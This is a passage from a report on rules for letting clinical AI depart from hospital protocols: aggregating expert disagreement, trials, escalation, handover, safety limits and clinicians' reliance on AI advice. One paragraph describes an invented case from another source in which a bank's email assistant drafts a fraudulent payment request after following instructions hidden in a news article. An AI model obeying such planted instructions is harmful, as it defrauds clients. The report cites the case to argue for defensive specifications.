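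Real disputes often combine several of these. In September 2021 the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, which advises the UK government, declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15. It considered the medical benefit too small, given the uncertainty about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did recommend them, and the UK government authorised them a few days after the committee's decision. As *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* (2025) explains, the committee had considered only medical risks and benefits, while the government also took account of disrupted schooling and mental health. The committee and the CDC officials may have differed over the facts or over how much evidence was enough, but the committee and the government were partly answering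 different questions.

### How to tell the kinds apart

A single rating from 1 to 9 combines an expert's forecast with their values. The organisers can separate them by asking each expert how many serious glucose lows and days of high glucose they expect under each option, and how many days of high glucose they would accept to prevent one serious low. Experts whose forecasts differ disagree about facts, while those who make the same forecast but would accept a different number of days disagree about values.

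A method from machine ethics can help find differences in how experts describe cases. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program that works out ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases (*GenEth*, 2014). In this program, each possible action gets a whole-number score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty, such as preventing harm or respecting a patient's wishes. The program then compares the scores of two actions. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicists gave opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction. The ethicists must then name a feature they had left out or score an existing one more finely.

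When two experts give opposite ratings, a hospital can ask both to list in writing the facts about the patient that mattered to them. If only one list includes kidney failure, the experts based their ratings on different facts.

The organisers can check for noise by having the experts rate some statements again a few weeks later, in a different order. If one expert's two ratings of a statement differ about as much as two experts' ratings do, noise may explain most of the disagreement. These checks are reasonable, but the support for them comes from argument rather than from a test on hospital panels.

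There is evidence that noise does not explain all the differences among experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed forecasts by 530 experts in 49 studies and randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If some experts had done better only by luck, the shuffled panels should have resembled the real ones. They rejected the hypothesis of luck alone at significance levels between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², so some experts were better than others at judging uncertainty.

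### Nine estimates of one departure

An invented example is useful for comparing the rules. Suppose a protocol causes 4 serious harms per 1,000 patients, and nine experts estimate the harm from a departure that an AI system would make. Six expect 2 per 1,000 and three expect 10. A majority favours the departure, but the average estimate, giving each expert equal weight, is:

(6 × 2 + 3 × 10) / 9 = 42/9 ≈ 4.7

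A hospital that wants the fewest expected harms would therefore reject a departure that two-thirds of its experts support. The supporters expect it to prevent 2 harms per 1,000, while the opponents expect it to cause 6 more, and a vote would not reflect the size of these differences. The result is close. If two of the nine experts had expected 10 harms per 1,000, instead of three, the average would have been 3.8 and the hospital would have accepted the departure.

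Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that analysts should not combine experts' single-number estimates at all, because extreme errors are common enough to distort the average. If one of the three pessimists had said 50 instead of 10, the average would have risen to 9.1.

Cooke recommends asking each expert for a probability distribution and combining the distributions. In one CDC exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. Combining the full distributions and then taking the median gave a result close to 200.

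The figure of 4.7 is correct only if each expert's number is the average of all the outcomes they think possible, weighted by probability. If the numbers are best guesses, they may leave out a small chance of a much worse result, in which case the expected harm would be higher than 4.7.

### No autonomous action without agreement

The Andersons propose the strictest rule. They argue that where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right, machines should not make decisions and humans should stay in the loop. One of their premises, set out in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), is that machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible. The World Economic Forum's *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016) adds that ignoring disagreement could cause a backlash against all autonomous machines.

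The Andersons applied their approach to a robot that reminds patients to take medicine. They wrote in *Scientific American* that it could choose whether and when to remind a patient again, or accept the patient's refusal. Another reminder may protect the patient's health, but it also puts pressure on someone who has said no. They later connected their program to a simulator for Nao, a small humanoid robot. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the robot chose among six actions, including charging itself and notifying an overseer.

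They also asked five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving, and 123 of the 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. One of the five had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time, while the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85 per cent). Sixty per cent of the questions came from cases the program had learned from.

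At least one ethicist disagreed with the program on 11 of the 28 questions. The Andersons still concluded that there was a consensus on all 28, because a majority agreed with the program each time. If their rule required unanimity, it would have stopped the program in those 11 cases. In practice they seem to accept a majority, and the hospital has to decide how large that majority must be.

In the same collection of responses, the philosopher Fabio Fossa objects that a machine that freezes whenever a situation calls for moral judgement loses much of its point. In medicine, handing the decision to a doctor also leaves the experts' disagreement unresolved, so the patient's treatment may depend on who is on duty. The Andersons could reply that a doctor can discuss the choice with the patient and answer for it afterwards. This is a good reply when the dispute is about values, but it is weaker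 when the dispute is about how often the treatment causes harm, because the doctor on duty may know no more than the panel did.

Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, suggests giving machines limited freedom within situations that people have defined in advance. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair lets an impatient user steer and set the speed, but takes back control if the user is about to hit something. A dosing system could similarly have some freedom within a range that all experts consider safe, even if they disagree about the best dose.

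### A supermajority

A hospital could instead permit a departure if, say, 75 per cent of the panel supports it. This assumes that most experts are more often right than wrong, and that permitting a bad departure is worse than blocking a good one. With nine experts, the threshold requires seven votes, so the departure in the example fails.

Requiring more experts to agree blocks good departures as well as bad ones. Suppose each of nine experts judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. A simple majority would accept 90 per cent of good departures and 10 per cent of bad ones. Requiring seven votes would reduce these figures to 46 per cent of good departures and 0.4 per cent of bad ones. If the experts share mistaken beliefs, a higher threshold gives much less protection against bad departures.

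There is little evidence on where to set the threshold, and the closest comes from research on clinical trials. Johnson and colleagues asked people in the UK how divided opinion about two treatments should be for a trial to be ethical. According to *A statistical framework for quantifying clinical equipoise for individual cases*, fewer than 3 per cent would accept a trial if the split was more uneven than 80 to 20. This suggests that the public considers a question largely settled at about 80 per cent agreement, but the participants were not judging permissions for AI.

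Majorities can also form for bad reasons. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's warning about communities whose members uncritically adopt a leader's opinion, and adds that career incentives can influence experts' claims. Supporters of a supermajority can answer that a vote is simple and does not require experts to quantify harms they can barely estimate. A vote is most useful when the possible harms on each side are similar in size.

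### Support from any respectable body of experts

A more permissive rule would allow a departure if a respectable body of experts, even a minority, supports it. Courts have used a related test to judge doctors. The premise is that a competent doctor in that minority could give the treatment, so a patient who receives it from a machine is not getting substandard care.

*Rejoinder*, a reply in a debate about trial design, similarly argues that if 40 per cent of experts may ethically give a treatment to all their patients, it cannot be unethical to let patients in a trial receive it by chance.

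The argument is harder to extend to a system that treats everyone the same way. If the example is reversed, so that three experts expect 2 harms per 1,000 and six expect 10, the average is 7.3, nearly twice the protocol's rate. The rule would still permit the departure if the three counted as respectable. A few doctors who follow a minority view put only their own patients at risk, but an autonomous system could apply that view to every patient in the hospital. A system's maker could also search for experts who support its product.

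The hospital could require the supporting experts to be independent of the system's maker and to publish their reasons. It could also limit the rule to advisory systems, where a clinician still decides whether to follow the minority view for a particular patient.

### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge uncertainty. Before estimating the harm from a departure, the experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. For example, they might estimate how many of last year's insulin patients had low glucose overnight.

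For each question, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These three values create four intervals, into which the true answers should fall 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The organisers then calculate how far the expert's results differ from this pattern:

T = 2N Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

Here N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To get the expert's weight, the organisers multiply this score by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

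Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The true answers fall into the first expert's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and into the second's 2, 3, 3 and 2 times. Their calibration scores are about 0.83 and 0.10, so if their ranges are equally informative, the first expert gets about eight times the weight of the second.

In the example, the departure causes less expected harm than the protocol if the three pessimists have less than a quarter of the total weight. The expected harm would be 3.6 per 1,000 if testing gave them 20 per cent of the weight, and 6 per 1,000 if it gave them 50 per cent. The organisers should not guess these weights from seniority. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

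The main evidence for the method is its performance on new questions. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80 per cent of the test questions in each study, then used the rest to compare them with equal weights. The test-based weights did better in 42 of 49 studies. An older comparison favoured them in 44 of 45, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that it used the same questions to set and evaluate the weights. That comparison also used Cooke's own scoring formula, which may have favoured his method.

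The newer comparison removes the first problem but not the second. The tested weights were also slightly less well calibrated than equal weights on new questions (average scores of 0.43 and 0.54). Their advantage came from narrower ranges, which may matter less to a hospital worried about rare harms.

Ten test questions may not be enough to distinguish good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Experts are even harder to judge when the questions are related. If all the questions concern one month in which a batch of glucose sensors was faulty, that event may make every expert look poor. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated related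 questions and found that a test meant to reject 5 per cent of well-calibrated experts could reject up to 68 per cent. Organisers should therefore take questions from different hospitals, periods and kinds of patient.

Weighting experts' opinions by their accuracy suits disputes about facts, but it cannot settle a dispute about values, such as how many days of high glucose are worth accepting to avoid one serious low, because there is no known answer to score the experts against.

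### Randomising under equipoise

If experts cannot agree which treatment is better, a trial may be the best way to find out. Doctors once thought it ethical to enter patients in a trial only if the investigator had no preference between the treatments. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) observed that this made trials almost impossible to start or finish, since investigators usually have a preference. He proposed clinical equipoise instead, which requires honest disagreement in the expert community. An investigator who prefers one treatment can still run the trial, because other competent experts prefer the other.

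The nine experts in the example are divided, so a trial could randomly assign patients to the protocol or the departure. *Rejoinder* argues that equipoise does not require an equal split, so a six-to-three split could qualify. However, *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* calls equipoise necessary but not sufficient, because the doctor also has a duty of care to each participant. A trial must also be able to change experts' minds, a requirement that *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* attributes to Nicolas Fillion.

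That requirement is hard to meet when harm is rare. A trial would need about 11,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 4 to 2 harms per 1,000, and about 3,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 10. A single hospital might never finish the larger trial, but many hospitals together could.

Some trials assign more patients to whichever treatment is doing better as results come in. Critics say this breaks equipoise because the trial then favours one treatment. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* replies that the objection wrongly assumes both that equipoise means equal probabilities and that the odds of assignment express one person's beliefs.

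A debate in the *BMJ* also addressed whether equipoise should be required at all. Rid and Miller called the requirement a mistake, because research need not follow the norms of ordinary care. In reply, Hey, London and colleagues argued that there is no better way to justify patients' participation, and that the alternatives require more altruism from patients without clear benefits in return. On either view, testing an AI system's departure in a trial has a practical advantage over putting it to a vote, because a trial produces new evidence about the departure instead of only showing what experts already believe.

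### Guarding against the worst case

A cautious hospital might choose the option whose worst plausible result is least bad. The protocol causes 4 harms per 1,000 and the departure might cause 10, so the hospital would keep the protocol. This rule is attractive when harm is irreversible and nobody trusts the probabilities. But it gives one pessimistic expert a veto, however weak their reasons. It can also be biased towards the protocol if nobody asks how bad the protocol's own worst result might be.

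A milder version compares how much the hospital would lose by choosing wrongly. If it departs from the protocol and the pessimists are right, it causes 6 more harms per 1,000 than the protocol would. If it keeps the protocol and the majority is right, it fails to prevent 2. The hospital again keeps the protocol, but now the decision also depends on how many harms departing could prevent. Both versions are arguments about how to choose under uncertainty, and neither has experimental support as a way of granting permissions to clinical AI.

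### Whether the protocol is a neutral default

Most of these rules require a reason to depart from the protocol but none for keeping it, so patients' safety can depend on which treatment was adopted first. Suppose the hospital in the example had adopted the departure years ago, and someone now proposed switching to what is currently the protocol. Each treatment's expected harms would be the same as before, but a rule that required agreement for any change would now protect the treatment with 4.7 expected harms instead of the one with 4.

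Keeping the protocol can also harm patients. If the majority is right, treating 10,000 patients under it causes 20 serious harms that departing from it would have prevented. If the pessimists are right, departing causes 60 extra serious harms. Keeping the protocol may well be the better choice on these figures, but only because of how the two harms compare.

Long use does not prove that a treatment works. *Does equipoise exist for masking children for COVID-19?* notes that clinicians strongly believed in many treatments that later proved ineffective in trials. *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis* points out the irony that doctors can give an unvalidated therapy without the informed consent that a trial would require.

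The protocol should still get some advantage, because staff know how to follow it and any change creates new opportunities for error. Its harm rate may also have been measured in real patients, while the departure's is estimated from experts' opinions. The hospital should include these considerations in its estimates, for instance by adding 0.5 harms per 1,000 to the departure's rate for mistakes during the change. If nobody has measured the protocol's harms, the panel should estimate them in the same way as the departure's.

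### Monitoring and reversibility

Now suppose the hospital checks patients more often, and this limits the harm the pessimists fear to 5 per 1,000. The average becomes (6 × 2 + 3 × 5)/9 = 3.0, so the hospital would permit the departure. Any limit below 8 would have brought the average under 4.

The vote, however, might not change. The three pessimists still expect more harm from the departure than from the protocol (5 versus 4), so they would still vote against it, even though the extra harm they expect has fallen from 6 to 1.

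| Rule | Without monitoring | With the feared harm limited to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous action where experts disagree | Reject | Reject |
| Simple majority | Permit | Permit |
| 75 per cent supermajority | Reject | Reject |
| Any respectable body of experts | Permit | Permit |
| Lowest expected harm, equal weights | Reject (4.7) | Permit (3.0) |
| Lowest expected harm, tested weights | Permit if the pessimists have under 25% of the weight | Permit if they have under 67% |
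| Equipoise | Trial only | Trial only |
| Least bad worst case | Reject | Reject |
| Smallest loss from a wrong choice | Reject | Permit |

The pessimists themselves should estimate how much harm would remain with the monitoring, because the maker has an interest in a low figure. The hospital should also ask how much the same monitoring would help patients under the protocol. If it cut the protocol's harms from 4 to 3 per 1,000, the departure would have no advantage.

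Being able to withdraw the permission can change the decision to grant it, even if monitoring does not protect the patients already being treated. Suppose the hospital permits the departure for 1,000 patients and withdraws permission if six or more suffer serious harm. If harms occur independently, it would withdraw permission about 93 per cent of the time if the pessimists are right, but only 2 per cent if the majority is right.

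If each expert's estimate counts equally, following the protocol for 10,000 patients would cause 40 serious harms, and a permission that nobody could withdraw would cause about 47. With the same estimates, the review after 1,000 patients lowers the expected number under the permission to about 30, because the hospital can then withdraw it.

A stopping rule, which withdraws the permission if patients are harmed, works only if harms appear quickly and staff record them. It also does not help patients who have already been hurt. Staff can often correct a reduced insulin dose within hours, but a surgeon cannot restore an organ after removing it. A good stopping rule is therefore a much weaker argument for permitting a departure that can cause permanent harm.

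### Graded permissions

When a panel is divided, the hospital can grant partial permission, to the extent that the kind of disagreement justifies it.

| Permission | What the system may do | Disagreement it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Propose the departure, which a clinician must then order | Facts, if the feared harm is permanent and a trial is impractical |
| Show both options | Present the protocol and the departure without ranking them | Values |
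| Act after sign-off | Carry out the departure once a clinician has approved it for that patient | How to describe the case |
| Act within a trial | Give whichever treatment the trial assigns | Facts that a trial could settle |
| Act with an expiry date | Depart without approval of each case until a set date | Noise, or a small dispute about facts if harm is reversible and monitoring works |

These pairings rest on argument and have not been tested. Randomised trials are a well-established way to compare treatments, but that does not show that a hospital would make better decisions by sorting its permissions this way.

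If a system shows both options, it should vary which comes first. If it acts after a clinician signs off, the clinician should confirm the fact the panel disagreed about. A question such as "Is the patient eating?" is more useful than an approve button, which doctors may press out of habit. Sign-off does not settle a general dispute about facts, such as the one between Utah's medical board and the state over renewals.

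When a dispute has several causes, the organisers should first clarify the description and repeat the ratings, because both take little effort and may remove much of the disagreement. They can then decide whether the remaining dispute about facts justifies a trial. They should leave disagreements about values until last, when the patient or the public can see what each choice is likely to do.

The committee should review the permission and decide whether to renew it before it expires. If the permission lapses because the committee didn't meet, patients return to the protocol without anyone having judged it better. The committee should therefore set the same review date for the protocol's own instruction and compare the harms recorded under the instruction with those recorded under the permission.

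## Handling a departure in a live case: limits, escalation, override and record

A permission sets out in advance what a system may do, but staff and software must apply it to individual patients, often within minutes and at night. For example, the insulin rule described earlier allows reductions of up to 30 per cent when glucose is falling fast, but requires a call to the prescriber after two reductions in six hours.

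### One departure from detection to audit

Suppose the system has already made one reduction for an intensive care patient, at midnight. The figures are invented.

1. At 3 a.m. the patient's glucose is 8.5 mmol/L, down from 12.0 an hour earlier. A second reading of 8.4 confirms the fall.
2. The software compares its plan with the protocol, which prescribes 4.0 units of insulin an hour at this glucose level. The system would give 2.8, so it labels the change a departure.
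3. It checks the limits. A rate of 2.8 is exactly 30 per cent below the protocol's, which the hard limit allows. But this is the second reduction in six hours, so it crosses a soft limit.
4. The system makes the reduction, which the permission covers, and escalates by calling the prescriber. If the two readings had disagreed, it should have abstained, leaving the rate alone and asking the nurse to send a blood sample to the laboratory.
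5. The prescriber learns from the nurse that the patient's tube feed stopped at 1.30. She overrides the system and orders 1.5 units an hour, with a glucose test every 30 minutes. The hard limit stops the system from choosing that rate, but it does not bind her.
6. The log stores the readings, both rates, the limit crossed, the time of the call, and the prescriber's order and reason.
7. A month later, an auditor finds four more overrides that followed a stopped feed. The hospital adds feeding to the facts the system must check before it changes a rate.

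The second and third steps work only if someone has written the protocol and its limits in a form that software can check. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) argues that most organisations using AI agents skip this work. In its invented example, a bank's email assistant has complete logs and only one permitted tool, yet it drafts a fraudulent payment request after reading instructions hidden in a news article. Nobody had written down that the assistant may use news to inform a summary but not to produce recommendations to clients.

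One proposal is a single versioned specification that controls what the software blocks, how developers test it and when it calls a human. The prototype handles data processing and is still under development, so it doesn't show whether the approach would work in hospitals. But version numbers would help an auditor, who needs to know which limits applied at the time of the case.

### York's guidance on authority and handover

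When software runs an infusion by itself, nearby staff can lose track of what it is doing and may then struggle to take over. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* lists what a hospital should settle beforehand. The guidance came from a research project on intravenous medicines in intensive care, described in the university's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*.

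The hospital first decides how much authority the system has, which may be less than a clinician's. It then sets hard limits, which the system must never cross, and soft limits, which it may cross but only as a warning to staff that a handover is coming. Staff also need to know whether the system monitors itself or is monitored independently. For the insulin rule, independent monitoring is safer, because a system that relies on a faulty glucose sensor would also rely on it when checking its own work.

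York's guidance uses the term "transfer state" for how the system behaves while a handover is pending. The system could carry on adjusting treatment, hold its output steady, or go back to the last output known to be safe. In the insulin case, carrying on might mean a third reduction that nobody has approved. Going back would be worse, because it would raise the rate from 2.8 to 4.0 units while glucose is still falling. Holding steady is the best option, but only for a short time, and the guidance tells hospitals to set a limit on how long the transfer state may last.

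After the handover, the system can switch off or stay in "hot standby", ready to resume. The hospital needs criteria for letting it resume, which in the example might be two hours of stable glucose and the prescriber's agreement. York recommends rehearsing handovers, first in simulation and then on the ward, and reviewing any that lead to harm or a near miss. The guidance is a checklist based on safety engineering and gives no figures for the limits or for how long a handover may take, so each hospital has to set its own.

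### When nobody answers in time

A rough deadline comes from dividing the distance to danger by the speed of change:

time available = (current value − dangerous value) / rate of fall

If a patient's glucose is 8.4 mmol/L and falling by 3.5 mmol/L an hour, it would reach the dangerous level of 4.0 in about 75 minutes. The hospital's deadline for acting should be much shorter, because insulin already in the body keeps working and the fall may speed up.

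| | Prescription refill | Insulin, glucose falling | Septic shock, blood pressure falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 14 days of tablets left | 8.4 mmol/L, falling 3.5 an hour | 65 mmHg, falling 1 a minute towards 55 |
| Time available | 14 days | About 75 minutes | 10 minutes |
| While waiting | Issue nothing; the patient takes the remaining tablets | Hold the reduced rate | Carry on with the protocol's treatment and sound an alarm |
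| If nobody answers | Pass the request to another prescriber well before the tablets run out | Call a second prescriber after 15 minutes; the nurse may pause the infusion and retest | Call the hospital's emergency team at once |

Delaying a refill by a day does no harm if the patient has tablets left, whereas a wrong renewal could. Once the supply runs out, delay becomes dangerous too, since a patient who suddenly stops an anticoagulant may have a stroke. Refusing a renewal without alerting anyone is therefore not a safe way for the system to fail.

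In septic shock, any delay in treatment is dangerous. More than 40 per cent of patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and treatment traditionally aims to keep mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. The system should keep giving the protocol treatment while it calls for help, even if it has proposed something different, because freezing the vasopressor dose would itself be a treatment decision, and probably a bad one.

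Some evidence suggests that a quick human response matters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so the patients may have differed in other ways. The same review reports that only 12 per cent of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model were correct in an independent test. Staff who receive about seven false alarms for every real one will respond more slowly, so a hospital that sets too many soft limits makes important calls easier to miss.

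Device makers already plan for technical faults. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. According to a summary by RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, such a device enters a fallback mode when it detects a fault and stops operating. An unanswered call is not a device fault, so the hospital has to define the fallback for that case itself.

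### Delegating only some cases

Another way to reduce the load on staff is to sort cases by who decides them. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups. The AI decides the first group alone, clinicians decide the second without seeing its prediction, and clinicians decide the third with its help. The sorting depends on the type of task, the clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of the AI and of humans.

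Their example is COBIx, software that examines biopsies from the large bowel, of which 30 to 40 per cent are normal. The software could report a biopsy on its own if it is confident that the tissue is normal and the doctor who took the sample also saw nothing abnormal. If the doctor did see something, a pathologist must review the slide. Slides from patients who have had certain transplants also go to a pathologist, because the software has not learned to recognise a rare complication of those transplants. If the software is confident that the tissue is abnormal, the slide goes to a pathologist with the AI's prediction, since a missed cancer would do the most harm.

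Confidence alone is a poor criterion because neural networks are often confident when they are wrong, but it can be useful if developers check it against results. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagnostic system, Decision2Care, on the records of 546 emergency admissions. The system was right in 86.5 per cent of cases overall and in 98.5 per cent of the half in which it was most confident. It still made about four mistakes in that half, and errors like these are why Jia's team wants a second, independent sign, such as the endoscopy result.

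Jia and colleagues did not test their workflow on patients, and two of them co-founded Histofy, a company in this field. They acknowledge that the share of time saved would be smaller than the share of cases delegated, because normal slides are quick to read, and that trainees would see fewer normal cases to learn from. They consider intensive care less suitable than pathology because patients there vary more and need adjustments in real time.

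The hospital can still use the factors to narrow the insulin permission. It could let the AI system make small dose reductions, which staff can reverse within hours, for patients whose feeding has not changed and whose two glucose readings agree. Other patients' cases would go to a clinician.

### Safety constraints on the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022) tried to set limits for the AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier. Experts defined four decisions that would usually be dangerous, and the team counted how often clinicians had made them in 984,269 recorded decision points from intensive care.

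| Unsafe decision | Patients at risk | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Normal blood pressure, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid, and high pressure in the central veins | 37.4% |

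The first and third rows are failures to act, so a rule that only capped doses would miss them.

The researchers retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error, for each decision they had defined as unsafe. Clinicians had made 21,489 such decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929, or 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians. A penalty in training makes unsafe decisions less likely but does not prevent them all, so a hard limit needs a separate check that blocks the order when the system runs.

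Not every limit should be that strict. The first row of the table would work better as a soft limit that triggers a call to a doctor, because some clinicians probably tolerated low blood pressure on purpose in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and the data may have included people at the end of life. Festor and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better when clinicians avoided the four decisions.

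Komorowski and colleagues had already set a different kind of limit on the AI Clinician by restricting it to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. More than two-thirds of its suggestions were treatments that doctors had chosen at least 5 per cent of the time. This limit prevents bizarre doses, but common practice is not always safe, as the table shows. It would also block an unusual departure that was right.

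### Ventilators and insulin pumps

For decades, intensive care units have used software that proposes treatment under a protocol. *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation* (1999), by Thomas East, Alan Morris and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in ten American hospitals, with 200 patients who had acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. The software turned a detailed protocol into specific ventilator instructions, which clinicians could decline. Clinicians followed 94 per cent of its 38,546 instructions, so they declined roughly 2,300.

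Survival did not differ between the groups, but patients treated under the computerised protocol had less organ dysfunction and less lung damage from overinflation. The trial compared the whole protocol with usual care, so it cannot show whether clinicians were right to decline particular instructions.

*An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* describes the use of such protocols at Intermountain Healthcare, which had 17 intensive care units and ventilated more than 4,000 adults a year. A physician orders the protocol, the software proposes each change of settings, and usually a respiratory therapist decides whether to make it. Some newer ventilators change their own settings, and *A pilot prospective study on closed loop controlled ventilation and oxygenation* tested one on stable children.

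The level of detail in the instructions probably matters. Jouvet, Hernert and Wysocki (2011) note in *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* that staff often comply poorly with written protocols. Morris argues in *2023 MCBK global meeting* that most decision tools lack detail, so clinicians have to supply the missing logic and introduce their own biases. A therapist can accept or refuse an instruction to lower the oxygen from 60 to 50 per cent, and a reviewer can tell afterwards which happened, but neither is possible with advice to "optimise oxygenation".

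Insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes go further and adjust insulin without anyone approving each dose. One widely used algorithm, Control-IQ, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead from a sensor under the skin. In its original version, it stops insulin if it predicts a level below 3.9 mmol/L. If it predicts a level above 10 mmol/L, it can give an extra dose, but only 60 per cent of the calculated correction and at most once an hour, which leaves time to see the effect of one dose before the next.

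Brown and colleagues tested the system in 168 people for six months (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019). Time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with the algorithm and stayed at 59 per cent in the comparison group, which used a sensor and pump without the algorithm. An older pump, the MiniMed 670G, has the kind of transfer state York recommends. If it loses reliable sensor data, it gives a fixed low dose for up to 90 minutes and then returns control to the user.

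These precedents support automatic treatment within narrow limits, but not automatic departures from protocol. The ventilator software and the pumps both follow rules that people wrote, and clinicians made the departures in East's trial.

### Whether clinicians catch bad advice

In experiments, clinicians have both accepted bad advice and rejected good advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, but radiologists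 might be less alert to rare ones.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. It also reports that people defer more when advice is hard to check, and that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. So a hospital cannot prevent clinicians from accepting wrong advice just by adding a paragraph of reasons to the approval screen.

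Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

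The most relevant experiment for sepsis is more encouraging. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each, with advice from a system that often did badly on such patients. Five experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

| Advice shown | Best-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
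|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than the recommendations. They often adjusted bad advice by one step, such as by choosing a slightly different dose of fluid, instead of simply ignoring it, and the adjusted plans were usually better. But they also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided physicians did (26.8 against 8.0 per cent), and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. The improvement over unaided physicians (56.3 against 47.1 per cent) was not statistically significant.

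An approval screen should therefore let the clinician change the dose as well as accept or reject it. The experiment also casts some doubt on showing two unranked options when experts disagree about values. Several physicians found conflicting options confusing, and this format did no better than giving no advice. However, the options came from the system's ranking of mortality risk, and the physicians were not weighing a patient's own priorities. The experiment also used written cases, and "best" meant what five experts preferred.

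### What clinicians want beside a protocol

Clinicians may resist a departure because of when it comes in a patient's care. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, observed six intensive care teams and asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about sepsis cases. The doctors wanted AI only to confirm what they were doing in steps that protocols already cover, such as starting fluids and antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis. They were more interested in its help with decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much more fluid to give or when to withdraw support. Five clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* had similar preferences.

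Departures from a protocol usually concern steps the protocol covers, and clinicians are least inclined to listen to the AI on those steps. They want help with discretionary decisions, but the AI may be weaker there. The team that ran the 228-physician experiment evaluated its AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. The system's policy scored better than the clinicians' overall, but its advantage disappeared in some groups of complex patients.

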